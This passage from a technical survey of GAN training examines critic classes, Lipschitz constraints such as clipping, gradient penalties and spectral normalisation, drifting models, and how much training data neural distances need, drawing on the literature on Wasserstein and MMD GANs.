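An MMD GAN learns its kernel by training a critic. A network $\psi$ turns each image into a list of features, and the MMD uses the kernel $k(\psi(x),\psi(y))$. Training adjusts $\psi$ to increase the MMD and the generator to reduce it. The largest MMD over $\psi$ is still an IPM, whose critic class is the union of the unit balls for every $\psi$ the network can represent. Bińkowski and colleagues kept the critic smooth with a penalty on its gradient, and in 2018 their MMD GANs matched Wasserstein GANs while using smaller critic networks. They also corrected a claim that only the Wasserstein loss gives the generator biased gradients. Both methods give unbiased gradients when the critic is held fixed, but biased ones when it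 is learned from a finite sample.

### Limits that hold only on average

Fisher and Sobolev GANs, both from 2017, appear in Jolicoeur-Martineau's list of GANs based on IPMs. They limit the critic on average, whereas a Lipschitz limit applies at every point. A Fisher critic must keep its mean squared score at or below 1, where the mean is taken over an equal mixture of real and generated samples. A Sobolev critic must do the same with its mean squared slope. The Fisher critic's score or the Sobolev critic's slope can therefore be large in a small region if it is small elsewhere.

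Both limits depend on where the generator currently puts its samples, so the class changes during training. The Fisher distance therefore has a loss in the form of an IPM but is not, strictly, a distance over one fixed class. Under the coin test it is 1.15 for the lopsided pair and 1 for the mirrored pair. It limits the size of the score but not its slope, so it does not help with the parallel lines, where it equals 2 for every $\theta$ other than 0.

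### A critic class that separates distributions can still be weak

In practice, GANs replace each of these classes with the much smaller set of functions that a network can represent. Zero distance can still imply equal distributions. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does if the span of the class, meaning the weighted sums of its critics plus a constant, is dense in the bounded continuous functions. At zero distance, every such sum has the same average on $P$ and $Q$. For any bounded continuous function $g$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, one of these sums stays within $\varepsilon$ of $g$ at every point, so the two averages of $g$ differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary, the averages are equal, and two distributions that give every bounded continuous function the same average are the same.

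Single neurons with any continuous, non-polynomial activation function qualify, as ReLU neurons do, as long as the samples lie in a bounded region. ReLU neurons still qualify when their weights stay within a fixed bound, because a neuron with small weights is a scaled-down copy of one with large weights. If a critic's averages over two distributions differ, they still differ after the critic is scaled down.

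The theorem concerns a distance of exactly zero, which no training run reaches. Zhang and colleagues also proved that if the distances from a sequence of distributions to $P$ tend to zero, the sequence converges weakly to $P$, but this result gives no rate. They warn that the ratio between a stronger distance and the network's own distance can be unbounded, as happens in the running example when the number of training points grows. With $n$ evenly spaced points on $[0,1]$ instead of four, the W1 distance from $P_n$ to the uniform distribution is $1/(4n)$, while the best single ReLU neuron with slope at most 1 gives a gap of only $1/(8n^2)$. W1 is therefore $2n$ times larger, which is the factor of 8 found earlier for four points and a factor of 100,000 for 50,000 points. The loss can thus be close to zero under a small critic while the distance under a rich one is much larger, which is one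 reason to use deep critics even though a single neuron would suffice in principle.

### Drifting models

A method from 2026 starts from almost the same ingredients as the MMD and gives up the distance. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, train a generator that makes an image in a single pass, as a GAN does, but with no critic. One training step goes as follows:

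1. Generate a batch of samples.
2. For each sample $x$, compute a drift $V(x)$, which pulls it towards real images and pushes it away from other generated ones. Similar images count for more.
3. Treat $x+V(x)$ as a fixed target, and change the generator's weights so that its output moves towards the target.

With $k$ for the kernel, $Y^+$ for real images and $Y^-$ for generated ones, the drift is

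$$V(x)=\frac{\mathbb E[k(x,Y^+)(Y^+-x)]}{\mathbb E[k(x,Y^+)]}-\frac{\mathbb E[k(x,Y^-)(Y^--x)]}{\mathbb E[k(x,Y^-)]}.$$

Without the two denominators, this is the slope of the MMD's best critic for a Gaussian kernel, up to a constant. A generator that minimises the squared MMD moves its samples in that direction. The denominators matter when a sample is far from all other points, because its similarities are then tiny, and so is its pull under the MMD. Dividing by the average similarity restores the pull to full size.

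The comparison on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, uses the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the features that an image classifier computes from generated and real images. Lower is better. Deng and colleagues first trained a plain MMD generator on the compressed codes of a pretrained autoencoder, and it scored 214.6, so the images were useless. Computing the same kind of drift on the features of a pretrained image encoder, at several scales, brought the score to 18.61. Rescaling the drift and adding guidance, which steers samples towards their class, lowered it to 10.72, and the denominators lowered it to 8.46. Larger models trained for longer reached 1.54 on the compressed codes and 1.61 directly on pixels. The best GAN in their pixel comparison, StyleGAN-XL, scored 2.30.

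Deng and colleagues describe the method as "not derived from a discrepancy between two distributions". They require only that the drift vanish when the two distributions are equal, which leaves them free to divide, rescale and combine drifts. Judging by their results, though, the difference from MMD seems smaller than that description implies. By far the largest single improvement, from 214.6 to 18.61, came from the features, while the drift still had the unnormalised form that corresponds to the MMD. The remaining changes then more than halved the score.

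Without a distance to minimise, a zero drift does not guarantee that the two distributions are equal. Deng and colleagues prove that it does for the Gaussian kernel, but for the Laplacian kernel, which they use on images, their proof covers only the case where both distributions are Gaussian. Esteban-Casadevall, Carrasco-Pollo and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Gradient Drifting Models*, attribute the problem to the direction of the pull. For a Gaussian kernel, the displacement $Y^+-x$ points in the direction in which similarity increases fastest and has the right length. For other kernels, it gives distant images too much influence. They replace the displacement with the kernel's gradient, after which zero drift implies equal distributions for every characteristic kernel. The new drift also descends a divergence again, the KL divergence between smoothed versions of the two distributions,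 provided that the moving samples are smoothed as well. This divergence is a distance like the one in the 2014 GAN, not an IPM.

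## Keeping the critic within its class, and the distance actually minimised

A Wasserstein GAN minimises W1 only if its critic is an optimal 1-Lipschitz function at every generator step, which no training loop achieves. In practice, people limit the critic's slope with methods that take less computation and train the critic briefly on small batches, so the generator minimises something other than W1.

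### Clipping the weights

Arjovsky and colleagues limited the critic's slope by limiting its weights. After each of the five critic updates that precede a generator update, their algorithm sets any critic weight above 0.01 to 0.01 and any below −0.01 to −0.01.

The slope limit $K$ that clipping imposes depends heavily on the architecture. A ReLU layer that connects 512 neurons to 512 others, with every weight at 0.01, can multiply the difference between two inputs by 5.12. Twelve such layers in a row allow slopes in the hundreds of millions. With 64 neurons per layer the factor is 0.64, and twelve layers allow a slope of at most 0.005.

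Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called weight clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". If the clipping range is wide, the weights take a long time to reach their limits, which makes the critic slower to train to its optimum. If the range is narrow, gradients can vanish in a deep network. They kept clipping because it was simple and already worked well, and invited others to improve on it.

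In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) showed that weight clipping made the gradient in a 12-layer critic grow or shrink exponentially from layer to layer at each of the three clipping limits they tried, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Clipping also pushed most weights to the two ends of the allowed range. The clipped critics were very simple functions that missed the finer structure of the data, even when trained to their optimum against a fixed generator.

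### Penalising the slope

Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a term in the critic's objective, which becomes

$$\mathbb E_{P_n}[f]-\mathbb E_{P_G}[f]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|-1)^2\big],\qquad \lambda=10.$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the image, and its length is the critic's slope at that image. To get each point $\hat x$, the algorithm draws a real image and a generated one and picks a random point on the straight line between them. It uses lines because the best 1-Lipschitz critic has slope exactly 1 along the line from a real sample to the generated sample that the optimal transport plan pairs with it. That plan is unknown during training, so the algorithm pairs samples at random, and the slope need not be 1 on those lines.

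The gradient penalty made training much more reliable. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random architectures and trained each on 32×32 images, once with the 2014 loss and once with their gradient-penalty loss. They counted a run as a success if its Inception score, which rates images by a classifier's outputs, exceeded 5. Both methods succeeded on 42 architectures, only the gradient penalty on 147, only the 2014 loss on none, and neither on 11.

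This "two-sided" penalty applies to slopes below 1 as well as above. When the generator is already perfect, every critic's gap is zero, but a flat critic has a penalty of 10 and a critic with slope 1 everywhere has none. The best critic is therefore sloped, and it pushes the generator away from the right answer. The one-sided version, $\lambda\,\mathbb E[\max(0,\|\nabla f\|-1)^2]$, avoids this by penalising only slopes above 1. Gulrajani and colleagues thought the two-sided version slightly better but did not investigate fully. *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport* (Milne and Nachman, 2021) reports that later studies found the one-sided version as good or better.

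Neither version gives W1, even with a perfect critic. Take the best 1-Lipschitz critic and multiply it by $1+s$. The gap rises to $(1+s)W_1$, and the one-sided penalty is at most $\lambda s^2$. Choosing $s=W_1/2\lambda$ gives an objective of

$$W_1+\frac{W_1^2}{4\lambda},$$

so the optimum is at least this large. With $\lambda=10$ the excess is negligible when W1 is 1, but it equals W1 when W1 is 40, and sets of photographs compared pixel by pixel can easily be that far apart.

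Milne and Nachman showed that the one-sided objective instead computes the cost of moving one distribution onto the other under congestion, where moving mass through a region costs extra when a lot of other mass also moves through it. This extra cost is lower where the sampled points $\hat x$ are dense. Their theorem requires both distributions to have bounded densities. The training distribution $P_n$ has no density, so the theorem applies to training against $P^*$, which isn't possible in practice.

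### Spectral normalisation, R1 and R2

A penalty still allows the critic to be steep where no sampled point falls. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, limits the critic's slope everywhere. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. No layer can then increase the distance between two inputs, and with ReLU activations the whole network can't either.

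The network's actual slope may be far below the guaranteed limit. Suppose one layer halves the second coordinate and leaves the first alone, and the next halves the first and leaves the second alone. Each has spectral norm 1, but together they halve every input. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, 2022) describes a remedy by Anil and colleagues, which uses orthonormal weight matrices and an activation that sorts its inputs. Such networks are 1-Lipschitz and can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

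The R1 and R2 penalties pull the slope towards 0 instead of 1:

$$R_1=\mathbb E_{P_n}\big[\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\big],\qquad R_2=\mathbb E_{P_G}\big[\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\big].$$

R1 penalises the critic's gradient at training images, and R2 penalises it at generated ones. With these penalties, a flat critic is optimal when the generator matches the data distribution, so the generator gets no gradient that would move it away.

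When the loss is the plain difference in average scores, using R1 and R2 together leads back to the Sobolev distance, which limits the critic's mean squared slope. If $d$ is that distance and both penalties have weight $\gamma$, a critic with mean squared slope $t^2$ can reach a gap of $td$ and incurs a penalty of $2\gamma t^2$. The best $t$ is $d/4\gamma$, and the objective becomes $d^2/8\gamma$. The weight therefore changes only the scale of the loss, whereas in the gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues it changes the loss's shape.

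### When the best critic makes the loss infinite

Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, proved that several of these penalties fail completely if the critic is good enough. They show in Proposition 5 that, for samples in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ with $d\ge 3$, the loss is infinite for every model distribution except $P_n$.

The proof uses a function that is unbounded near the training points, but a narrow spike illustrates the idea. Let the critic be 0 everywhere except within distance $r$ of one training point, where it forms a cone of height $H$ centred on that point.

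- Its slope is $H/r$, in a ball whose volume is proportional to $r^d$. The mean squared slope over the cube is therefore proportional to $H^2r^{d-2}$.
- In three dimensions this is $H^2r$ times a constant. A spike of height 10 and radius 0.0001 costs about 0.04. One of height 100 and radius 0.00000001 costs about 0.0004.
- If $P_G$ differs from $P_n$, some training point has probability less than $1/n$ under $P_G$. A spike there produces a gap that grows in proportion to $H$ as the spike narrows.

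The gap can thus grow without limit while the penalty shrinks to zero. On a line, the penalty for the same spike is $2H^2/r$, which rises as the spike narrows, so the one-dimensional running example does not have this problem.

The result needs strong assumptions. The critic may be any function with a continuous gradient, so unlike a network of fixed size with bounded weights, it can form spikes of any height and width. Training must also find the optimum. The penalty is an average over the whole cube, which Yang and E describe as a simplification of the penalties in use.

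For the gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues, that simplification determines the outcome. Every sampled line that involves a given training image ends at that image, so the sampled points crowd around it, and a spike there incurs as large a penalty as it would on a line. The difference $f(x)-f(y)$ is the integral of the critic's slope along the line from $y$ to $x$. If $M$ is the root mean square distance between a real and a generated image, and $g$ is the root mean square slope at the sampled points, the gap between the critic's mean values on real and generated images is at most $Mg$, while the penalty is at least $\lambda(g-1)^2$ once $g$ exceeds 1. The objective therefore cannot exceed $M+M^2/(4\lambda)$ for any critic.

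R1 and R2 provide no such protection. R1 penalises the critic's slope only at the training images, so a spike with a small flat top centred on one of them incurs no penalty. The R2 penalty is also almost zero if the generator's outputs have a bounded density in three or more dimensions. In that case, combining these penalties with a plain difference in scores allows an infinite loss. Hard limits on the slope, such as spectral normalisation, prevent this.

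### Finite networks, short training and small batches

Critics in practice are far from such optima. A network of fixed size can represent only part of the Lipschitz class, and Korotin and colleagues found that this matters even in two dimensions, where a critic with spectral normalisation failed to recover an optimal critic made of only four cones.

The critic also gets only a few updates per generator step, typically five. That might be enough to keep up with a slowly changing generator, but the critic may still not get close to the best Lipschitz critic. Yang and E studied a critic with a fixed random first layer, trained against a generator that already matches a uniform $P^*$, and showed that the time it needs to approach the best 1-Lipschitz critic grows faster than $n^{1-2/d}$. For images, whose dimension $d$ is large, this bound is nearly proportional to the number of training examples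 $n$.

The third source of error is the batch. A critic that fits the current batch perfectly measures the distance between two batches, and the generator that minimises this distance on average can have the wrong distribution. Suppose 1% of the training images show a cat and the images differ in no other way. The W1 distance between a batch and the generator is the absolute difference between their shares of cats. About 53% of batches of 64 images contain no cat, so the median share is 0. The median minimises the average absolute difference, so the generator with the lowest expected loss never produces a cat. Bellemare and colleagues proved in 2017 that this kind of bias exists for coin tosses at any batch size.

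In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) found the same fault on a collection of celebrity faces. On average, a batch of real faces was further from other real batches than a batch that repeated the average face was. A batch of cluster centres, each a blurry blend of similar faces, was closer still. A generator trained to minimise the exact distance between batches would therefore do better by producing blurs than by producing realistic faces.

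Ordinary training carries the critic over from batch to batch, so it does not fit each batch perfectly, and in this respect training it poorly is an advantage.

### What trained critics estimate

Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, compared critics' estimates of W1 with the true value, which a linear programme can compute exactly for small sets. They trained critics for 500 updates on two sets of 512 CIFAR-10 images. One of their methods, the c-transform, needs no limit on the critic's slope. It learns scores $f(x_j)$ for the images in one set and computes the score of each image $y$ in the other as $\min_j(\|x_j-y\|-f(x_j))$, where $\|x_j-y\|$ is the transport cost.

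| Method | Estimate after training on batches of 64 | Estimate after training on all 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 2.34 | 4.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 3.59 | 11.10 |
| c-transform | 24.16 | 24.77 |
| True W1 | 24.78 | 24.78 |

They then trained generators on faces with each method. The c-transform tracked the distance between batches well but gave blurry pictures that looked like averages of several faces. The gradient penalty tracked it badly but gave the best pictures.

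Training the critic for longer than five hundred updates does not close the gap. Stanczuk and colleagues trained critics with a gradient penalty for 300,000 updates on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and divided each estimate by the steepest slope they found in the critic. The true distance was 41.21, and the estimates were about a tenth of that across a range of penalties, batch sizes, learning rates and architectures.

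In both experiments, the two sets were real photographs from the same collection. If the split was random, both are samples from one distribution, whose distance from itself is 0. Nearly all of the 41.21 then reflects how far any particular photograph lies from any other, and a critic can find that gap only by learning which photographs belong to which set. The low estimates are therefore evidence that the critics did not fit individual images, which is good if the aim is new samples. This does not fully explain the underestimates, though. Stanczuk and colleagues also trained a GAN on a mixture of eight Gaussians in the plane, where sampling error is small, and at the end of training the true W1 was still 6.92 times the critic's normalised estimate.

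Korotin and colleagues tested critics on pairs of different distributions whose W1 is known. To build each pair, they chose a 1-Lipschitz function $u$ and moved each sample some way along a line on which $u$ falls with slope 1. The average drop in $u$ then equals the average distance moved, so by duality $u$ is an optimal critic and that distance is W1. None of the 11 methods they tried estimated W1 reliably on these pairs, and the estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

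But the generator uses only the critic's gradient, not the estimate, and the results for the gradient were better. On 64×64 faces, the cosine between the critic's gradient and the true one was above 0.9 for both gradient penalties, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Clipping and spectral normalisation scored clearly lower, though still above 0. A reasonable estimate can also come with a poor gradient. One batch-based method estimated W1 on faces reasonably well, but its gradient was almost at right angles to the true one. Korotin and colleagues did not train GANs on these critics, so their results do not show how accurate a gradient the generator needs.

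Stanczuk and colleagues conclude that Wasserstein GANs succeed because they do not approximate W1, which they consider a poor loss for images because it compares them pixel by pixel. When they replaced the critic with a near-exact computation of the distance between batches, they again got blurry faces with little variety. In another test, on low-dimensional data, a critic that is 1-Lipschitz by construction improved both the 2014 GAN and the Wasserstein GAN, which suggests that the slope limit matters more than the loss.

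The claim that Wasserstein GANs work because they minimise W1 is therefore wrong if it means that the critic's loss measures W1. The loss is not a reliable measure of training progress either. Arjovsky and colleagues saw it fall as images improved, but Stanczuk and colleagues saw no such fall with a gradient penalty. Korotin's test does not rule out the weaker claim that the generator moves roughly in the direction that reduces W1. The blurry pictures are evidence against using W1 between small batches as a training objective, but they do not show what a generator trained on the W1 between whole distributions would produce.

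### Relativistic losses with R1 and R2

The strongest recent GANs do not use the Wasserstein loss. R3GAN (Huang and colleagues, January 2025) combines R1 and R2 with the relativistic loss, in which the critic scores real and generated images in pairs. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits R3GAN, which uses a convolutional network, with the state of the art on 64×64 ImageNet images.

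Lin and colleagues use the same loss and penalties with a standard transformer, on which ordinary GAN training diverged. To estimate the penalties without second derivatives, they add Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 to an image, square the change in score and divide by $0.01^2$. For small noise, the average of this quantity is $\|\nabla f\|^2$. Applying this estimate to a quarter of each batch was enough. Since the relativistic loss depends only on differences between scores, they also add a small penalty that stops all scores from drifting up or down together.

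Lin and colleagues mainly change the generator's loss. The latent vector has the same dimension as the image, and an added term, proportional to $\mathbb E\|G(z)-z\|^2$, penalises the squared distance between each latent vector and the image generated from it. Many different generators can produce the same distribution of images, and Lin and colleagues attribute much of the instability of GANs to drift among them. The added term favours the one that moves the latent vectors least. Its weight falls during training, because a large weight would make the generator return its input unchanged.

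On 256×256 ImageNet images, their model scored an FID of 2.38 in a single pass. Versions with 56 and 112 layers scored 2.08 and 1.94, compared with 1.54 for the best drifting model.

The reading of the loss as an IPM applies to these systems only in part. The relativistic loss comes close to an IPM when the critic's scores are small. Writing $u=f(x)-f(y)$ for a real image $x$ and a generated image $y$,

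$$\mathbb E[\log\sigma(u)]+\log 2\approx\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E_{P_n}[f]-\mathbb E_{P_G}[f]\big)-\tfrac18\,\mathbb E[u^2].$$

Heavy R1 and R2 penalties keep the scores small, so the last term becomes negligible and the critic's objective approaches a multiple of the squared Sobolev distance. With light penalties, an unrestricted critic could use the spikes described above to push the loss to its upper bound of $\log 2$ for any generator whose outputs have a bounded density. The loss would then be as flat as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Only the limits of the network and its training would prevent this.

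The transport term fits the IPM interpretation least well because it depends on which latent vector produces which image. Two generators with identical output distributions can have different losses, so the total loss is not a distance between distributions while the term is active.

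## How much training data the distance needs

A generator's distance from the training distribution $P_n$ can be very different from its distance from $P^*$. The number of examples needed to bring the two distances close together depends mainly on the critic class, and can be anywhere from a few thousand to more than any realistic dataset contains.

### When the measured distance matches the true one

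Arora and colleagues took their definition of generalisation from classification, where a model generalises if its error on the training data is close to its error on new data. Draw a finite set of samples from a trained generator, and let $\hat P_G$ give each of them equal probability. The generator generalises under a distance $d$, with error $\varepsilon$, if with high probability

$$\big|\,d(P^*,P_G)-d(P_n,\hat P_G)\,\big|\le\varepsilon .$$

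The definition requires only that the two distances agree, so even a very poor generator generalises if it is as far from the training set as it is from $P^*$. Generalisation in this sense also does not depend on whether the outputs are new.

Arora and colleagues first showed that the Jensen–Shannon divergence and W1 fail this test in high dimensions. Let $P^*$ be a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions whose coordinates are independent with variance $1/d$, so a typical sample has length about 1. Draw $n$ training points from it, where $n$ may be any polynomial in $d$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between $P^*$ and $P_n$ is then $\log 2$, its largest possible value, and W1 is at least 1.1.

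As in the running example, the divergence is $\log 2$ because the two distributions do not overlap. The bound on W1 holds because, in high dimensions, two independent draws from this Gaussian are almost always about $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart. A fresh draw is therefore almost certainly more than 1.2 from every training point, so any plan that moves $P^*$ onto the training points must move nearly all the probability further than 1.2.

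A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values. In that many dimensions, the chance that a new draw falls within 1.2 of a given training point is below $10^{-32}$, so W1 would stay above 1.1 even with $10^{30}$ training points.

A perfect generator, with $P_G=P^*$, has a true W1 of 0 but a measured W1 of more than 1, while a generator that reproduces the training set has a measured W1 of about 0 but a true W1 of more than 1. Anyone who ranked them by W1 to the training data would choose the copier. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the samples does not fix the Jensen–Shannon divergence either. Arora and colleagues proved that when two independent samples from the same Gaussian are blurred with small enough noise, the divergence between them stays above $\log 2-1/n$.

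### Counting critics

Neural distances behave better, because a network with a fixed number of weights cannot represent very many essentially different critics. Suppose the critic has $p$ weights, confined to a ball of radius 1, and let $L$ be the most that any score can change per unit change in the weights. Suppose also that the measuring function $\varphi$, which the loss applies to the scores, has values between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ and slope at most $L_\varphi$. Theorem 3.1 of Arora and colleagues states that, for a universal constant $c$, a sample of size

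$$n\ \ge\ \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2\log(LL_\varphi p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

from each of two distributions gives their neural distance to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-e^{-p}$.

The proof is easiest to follow for the plain difference in average scores, with critics that have values between 0 and 1.

1. Fix one critic. By Hoeffding's inequality, its average over $n$ training examples differs from its average over $P^*$ by more than $\varepsilon/4$ with probability at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$.
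2. Make a finite list of critics such that every setting of the weights lies within $\varepsilon/8L$ of a listed one. A list of $(1+16L/\varepsilon)^p$ critics is long enough.
3. Multiply the failure probability by the length of the list. The product is tiny once $n$ exceeds a constant times $p\log(Lp/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$, and then every listed critic is accurate at the same time.
4. Take any other critic. Its scores differ from those of the nearest listed critic by at most $\varepsilon/8$ on every sample, so its two averages differ by at most $\varepsilon/4+\varepsilon/8+\varepsilon/8=\varepsilon/2$.
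5. Repeat the argument for the generated samples, which adds another $\varepsilon/2$. No critic's gap then moves by more than $\varepsilon$, and neither does the largest gap.

Steps 1 to 4 do not involve the generator. The guarantee therefore holds throughout training, even though the same examples are reused, provided that the generator is updated at most $e^p$ times.

For a critic with 10 million weights and an error of 0.1, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is a billion. The constants in the steps above raise this to about 50 billion when $L=1$, and a larger $L$ increases it only logarithmically. Using the truncated logarithm that Arora and colleagues mention, $\log(\delta+(1-\delta)t)$, multiplies the requirement by another 21 when $\delta=0.01$, because its range is 4.6 times as wide.

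For ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, $\sqrt{p/n}$ is about 2.8, but the distance cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The theorem only gives a sufficient amount of data and does not show that less would fail. Trained critics probably use only a small part of what their weights could represent.

### Rademacher complexity, and why the generator's size drops out

A measure of the critic class that does not count weights gives better numbers. Label each training example $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a fair coin, and ask how well the best critic in the class can match its scores to these meaningless labels $\tau_i$. The Rademacher complexity is the average result,

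$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\tau_i f(X_i)\Big],$$

over draws of the examples $X_i$ from $P^*$ and of the labels. If the class contains every function with values between $-1$ and 1, some critic matches any labelling perfectly and $R_n$ is 2 however large $n$ is. For linear critics with weights of length at most 1, on data in a ball of radius 1, it is at most $2/\sqrt n$ in any dimension, because the random signs mostly cancel.

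Zhang and colleagues used this quantity to bound how much worse a trained generator is than the best one in its class $\mathcal G$. If all critics have values between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest distance to $P_n$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$d_{\mathcal F}(P^*,P_G)-\inf_{Q\in\mathcal G}d_{\mathcal F}(P^*,Q)\ \le\ 2R_n(\mathcal F)+2\Delta\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\varepsilon .$$

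The right-hand side does not depend on $\mathcal G$. A generator with a billion weights gets the same guarantee as one with a thousand. This looks wrong to anyone used to classification, where a larger model needs more data, but the derivation is short. For any $Q$ in the generator class,

$$\begin{aligned}d_{\mathcal F}(P^*,P_G)&\le d_{\mathcal F}(P^*,P_n)+d_{\mathcal F}(P_n,P_G)\\&\le d_{\mathcal F}(P^*,P_n)+d_{\mathcal F}(P_n,Q)+\varepsilon\\&\le 2\,d_{\mathcal F}(P^*,P_n)+d_{\mathcal F}(P^*,Q)+\varepsilon .\end{aligned}$$

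The middle line holds because training has nearly minimised the distance to $P_n$, and the other two are triangle inequalities. The remaining term is the distance from $P^*$ to its own sample, which is fixed before training starts. The bound limits the differences that the critics can detect, and a generator that copies the training set also satisfies it.

For the maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel, the bound is about $8.9/\sqrt n$ at 95% confidence, in any number of dimensions. With $n = 50{,}000$ examples, this is about 0.04. For single ReLU neurons on data in the unit ball, the bound is about $12.6/\sqrt n$.

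The rate $1/\sqrt n$ is also the best possible. Ji and Liang (2018), in *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance*, proved that for every method of estimating a neural distance from $n$ examples, there is a pair of distributions on which the error is at least of that order with probability at least 1/4. For ReLU critics, their upper and lower bounds both grow with the product of the layers' norms and do not depend explicitly on the number of weights. The norm can be the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights.

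A critic with small weights thus needs less data, which is a reason to limit the weights apart from any effect on training. However, this bound multiplies the layers' Frobenius norms, and spectral normalisation does not keep that product small. An orthonormal 512×512 matrix has spectral norm 1 but Frobenius norm 22.6, and the product of the Frobenius norms over twelve such layers exceeds $10^{16}$. Zhang and colleagues instead adapt a bound that multiplies spectral norms, and suggest that it may help to explain why spectral normalisation works.

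### Large critic classes and small ones

The table gives the distance between $P^*$ and a sample of $n$ points from it for several classes, leaving out constants.

| Critic class | Distance from $P^*$ to its sample | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| All functions with values in $[0,1]$ | 1, if $P^*$ is continuous | no amount is enough |
| 1-Lipschitz functions in $d>2$ dimensions | $n^{-1/d}$ | $2^d$ times as much |
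| Networks with $p$ weights | $\sqrt{p/n}$, up to logarithms | about 4 times as much |
| Unit ball of a kernel space | $1/\sqrt n$ | 4 times as much |
| Single ReLU neurons with bounded weights | $1/\sqrt n$ | 4 times as much |

The rate $n^{-1/d}$ is the spacing of a grid of $n$ points in the $d$-dimensional unit cube. On the interval $[0,1]$, the running example's four training points are 1/4 apart. In ten dimensions, a grid with the same spacing has $4^{10}$ points, more than a million. A 1-Lipschitz critic can take higher values in the gaps than at the training points, so the W1 distance shrinks only as fast as the gaps do.

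Small critic classes avoid this because they don't detect the gaps, but they can also miss real faults. For single-neuron critics on data in a ball in $d$ dimensions, Zhang and colleagues show that the distance over 1-Lipschitz critics with values between $-1$ and 1 is at most of the order of the neuron distance raised to the power $2/(d+3)$. In ten dimensions, a neuron distance of 0.01 limits the Lipschitz distance only to about 0.5, up to a constant factor.

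Together, the two steps guarantee an error of order $n^{-1/(d+3)}$ in the stronger distance from $n$ examples. Training with Lipschitz critics directly would guarantee $n^{-1/d}$, which is hardly better. The difficulty therefore comes from measuring error in the stronger distance, and changing the critic cannot remove it.

Assumptions about $P^*$ can. Gerber, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Density estimation using the perceptron*, studied critics that are cruder still. Each one gives score 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, so the distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any half-space. Suppose that $P^*$ has a smooth density, with smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives that stay under control). From all densities that are equally smooth, choose the one closest to the training data by this distance. Its total variation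 distance from $P^*$ is at most of order

$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d+1)},$$

and the best that any method can achieve is $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. With $\beta=5$ in ten dimensions, the exponents are 0.238 and 0.25.

The proof first uses the same triangle inequalities as before to show that the chosen density is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of $P^*$ in the half-space distance. An inequality for smooth densities then turns this into a bound on total variation. Because a smooth bump cannot be both tall and narrow, two smooth densities that differ anywhere must differ noticeably on some half-space.

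Finding the best half-space takes more than polynomial time in the dimension unless P = NP. But Gerber and colleagues showed that averaging over half-spaces gives the energy distance, up to a constant. This is the MMD from the running example, and it keeps the same rate.

The result explains how weak critics could be good enough, but its main assumption is that every distribution the generator can produce is as smooth as $P^*$. This excludes any generator that outputs a finite set of points. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to build networks guaranteed to meet this condition, and ordinary GAN training does not enforce it.

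### How few outputs can fool a critic

Without such a restriction, a generator can output nothing but a large enough sample from $P^*$ and still look almost perfect, because the covering argument shows that such a sample is within $\varepsilon$ of $P^*$ for every critic with $p$ weights. Arora and colleagues conclude that a distribution with only about $p\log p/\varepsilon^2$ distinct outputs can nearly fool every critic of that size. More training data would not expose such a generator, because the limit is the critic's size.

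The outputs need not be training examples. They can be fresh draws from $P^*$, in which case the generator shows mode collapse without copying any training data.

In theory, a network can implement such a generator. Arora and colleagues take about $p\log p/\varepsilon^2$ small generators, each of which outputs samples near a single point, and join them into one network with an extra layer that picks one of them at random. Against this generator, the critic can do little better than output 1/2 everywhere. The combined network has on the order of $p^2$ weights, or $10^{14}$ if the critic has 10 million weights. The construction proves that the objective permits collapse, but it doesn't show that training leads to it.

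*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* applied its birthday-paradox test to trained GANs in 2017. A program picked the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and a person checked whether any pair was a duplicate. If about half the batches of $s$ images contain a duplicate, the generator has roughly $s^2$ distinct outputs.

The test must count near duplicates, because a continuous generator almost never produces the same pixels twice. On CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, produced near duplicates in at least half of batches of about 400. That suggests about 160,000 distinct faces by the rule above, or about 115,000 by the exact formula for equally likely outputs. Both are smaller than the training set. ALI, a GAN that also trains a network to map images back to latent vectors, needed batches of about 1,000 to produce near duplicates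 as often, which suggests up to a million faces.

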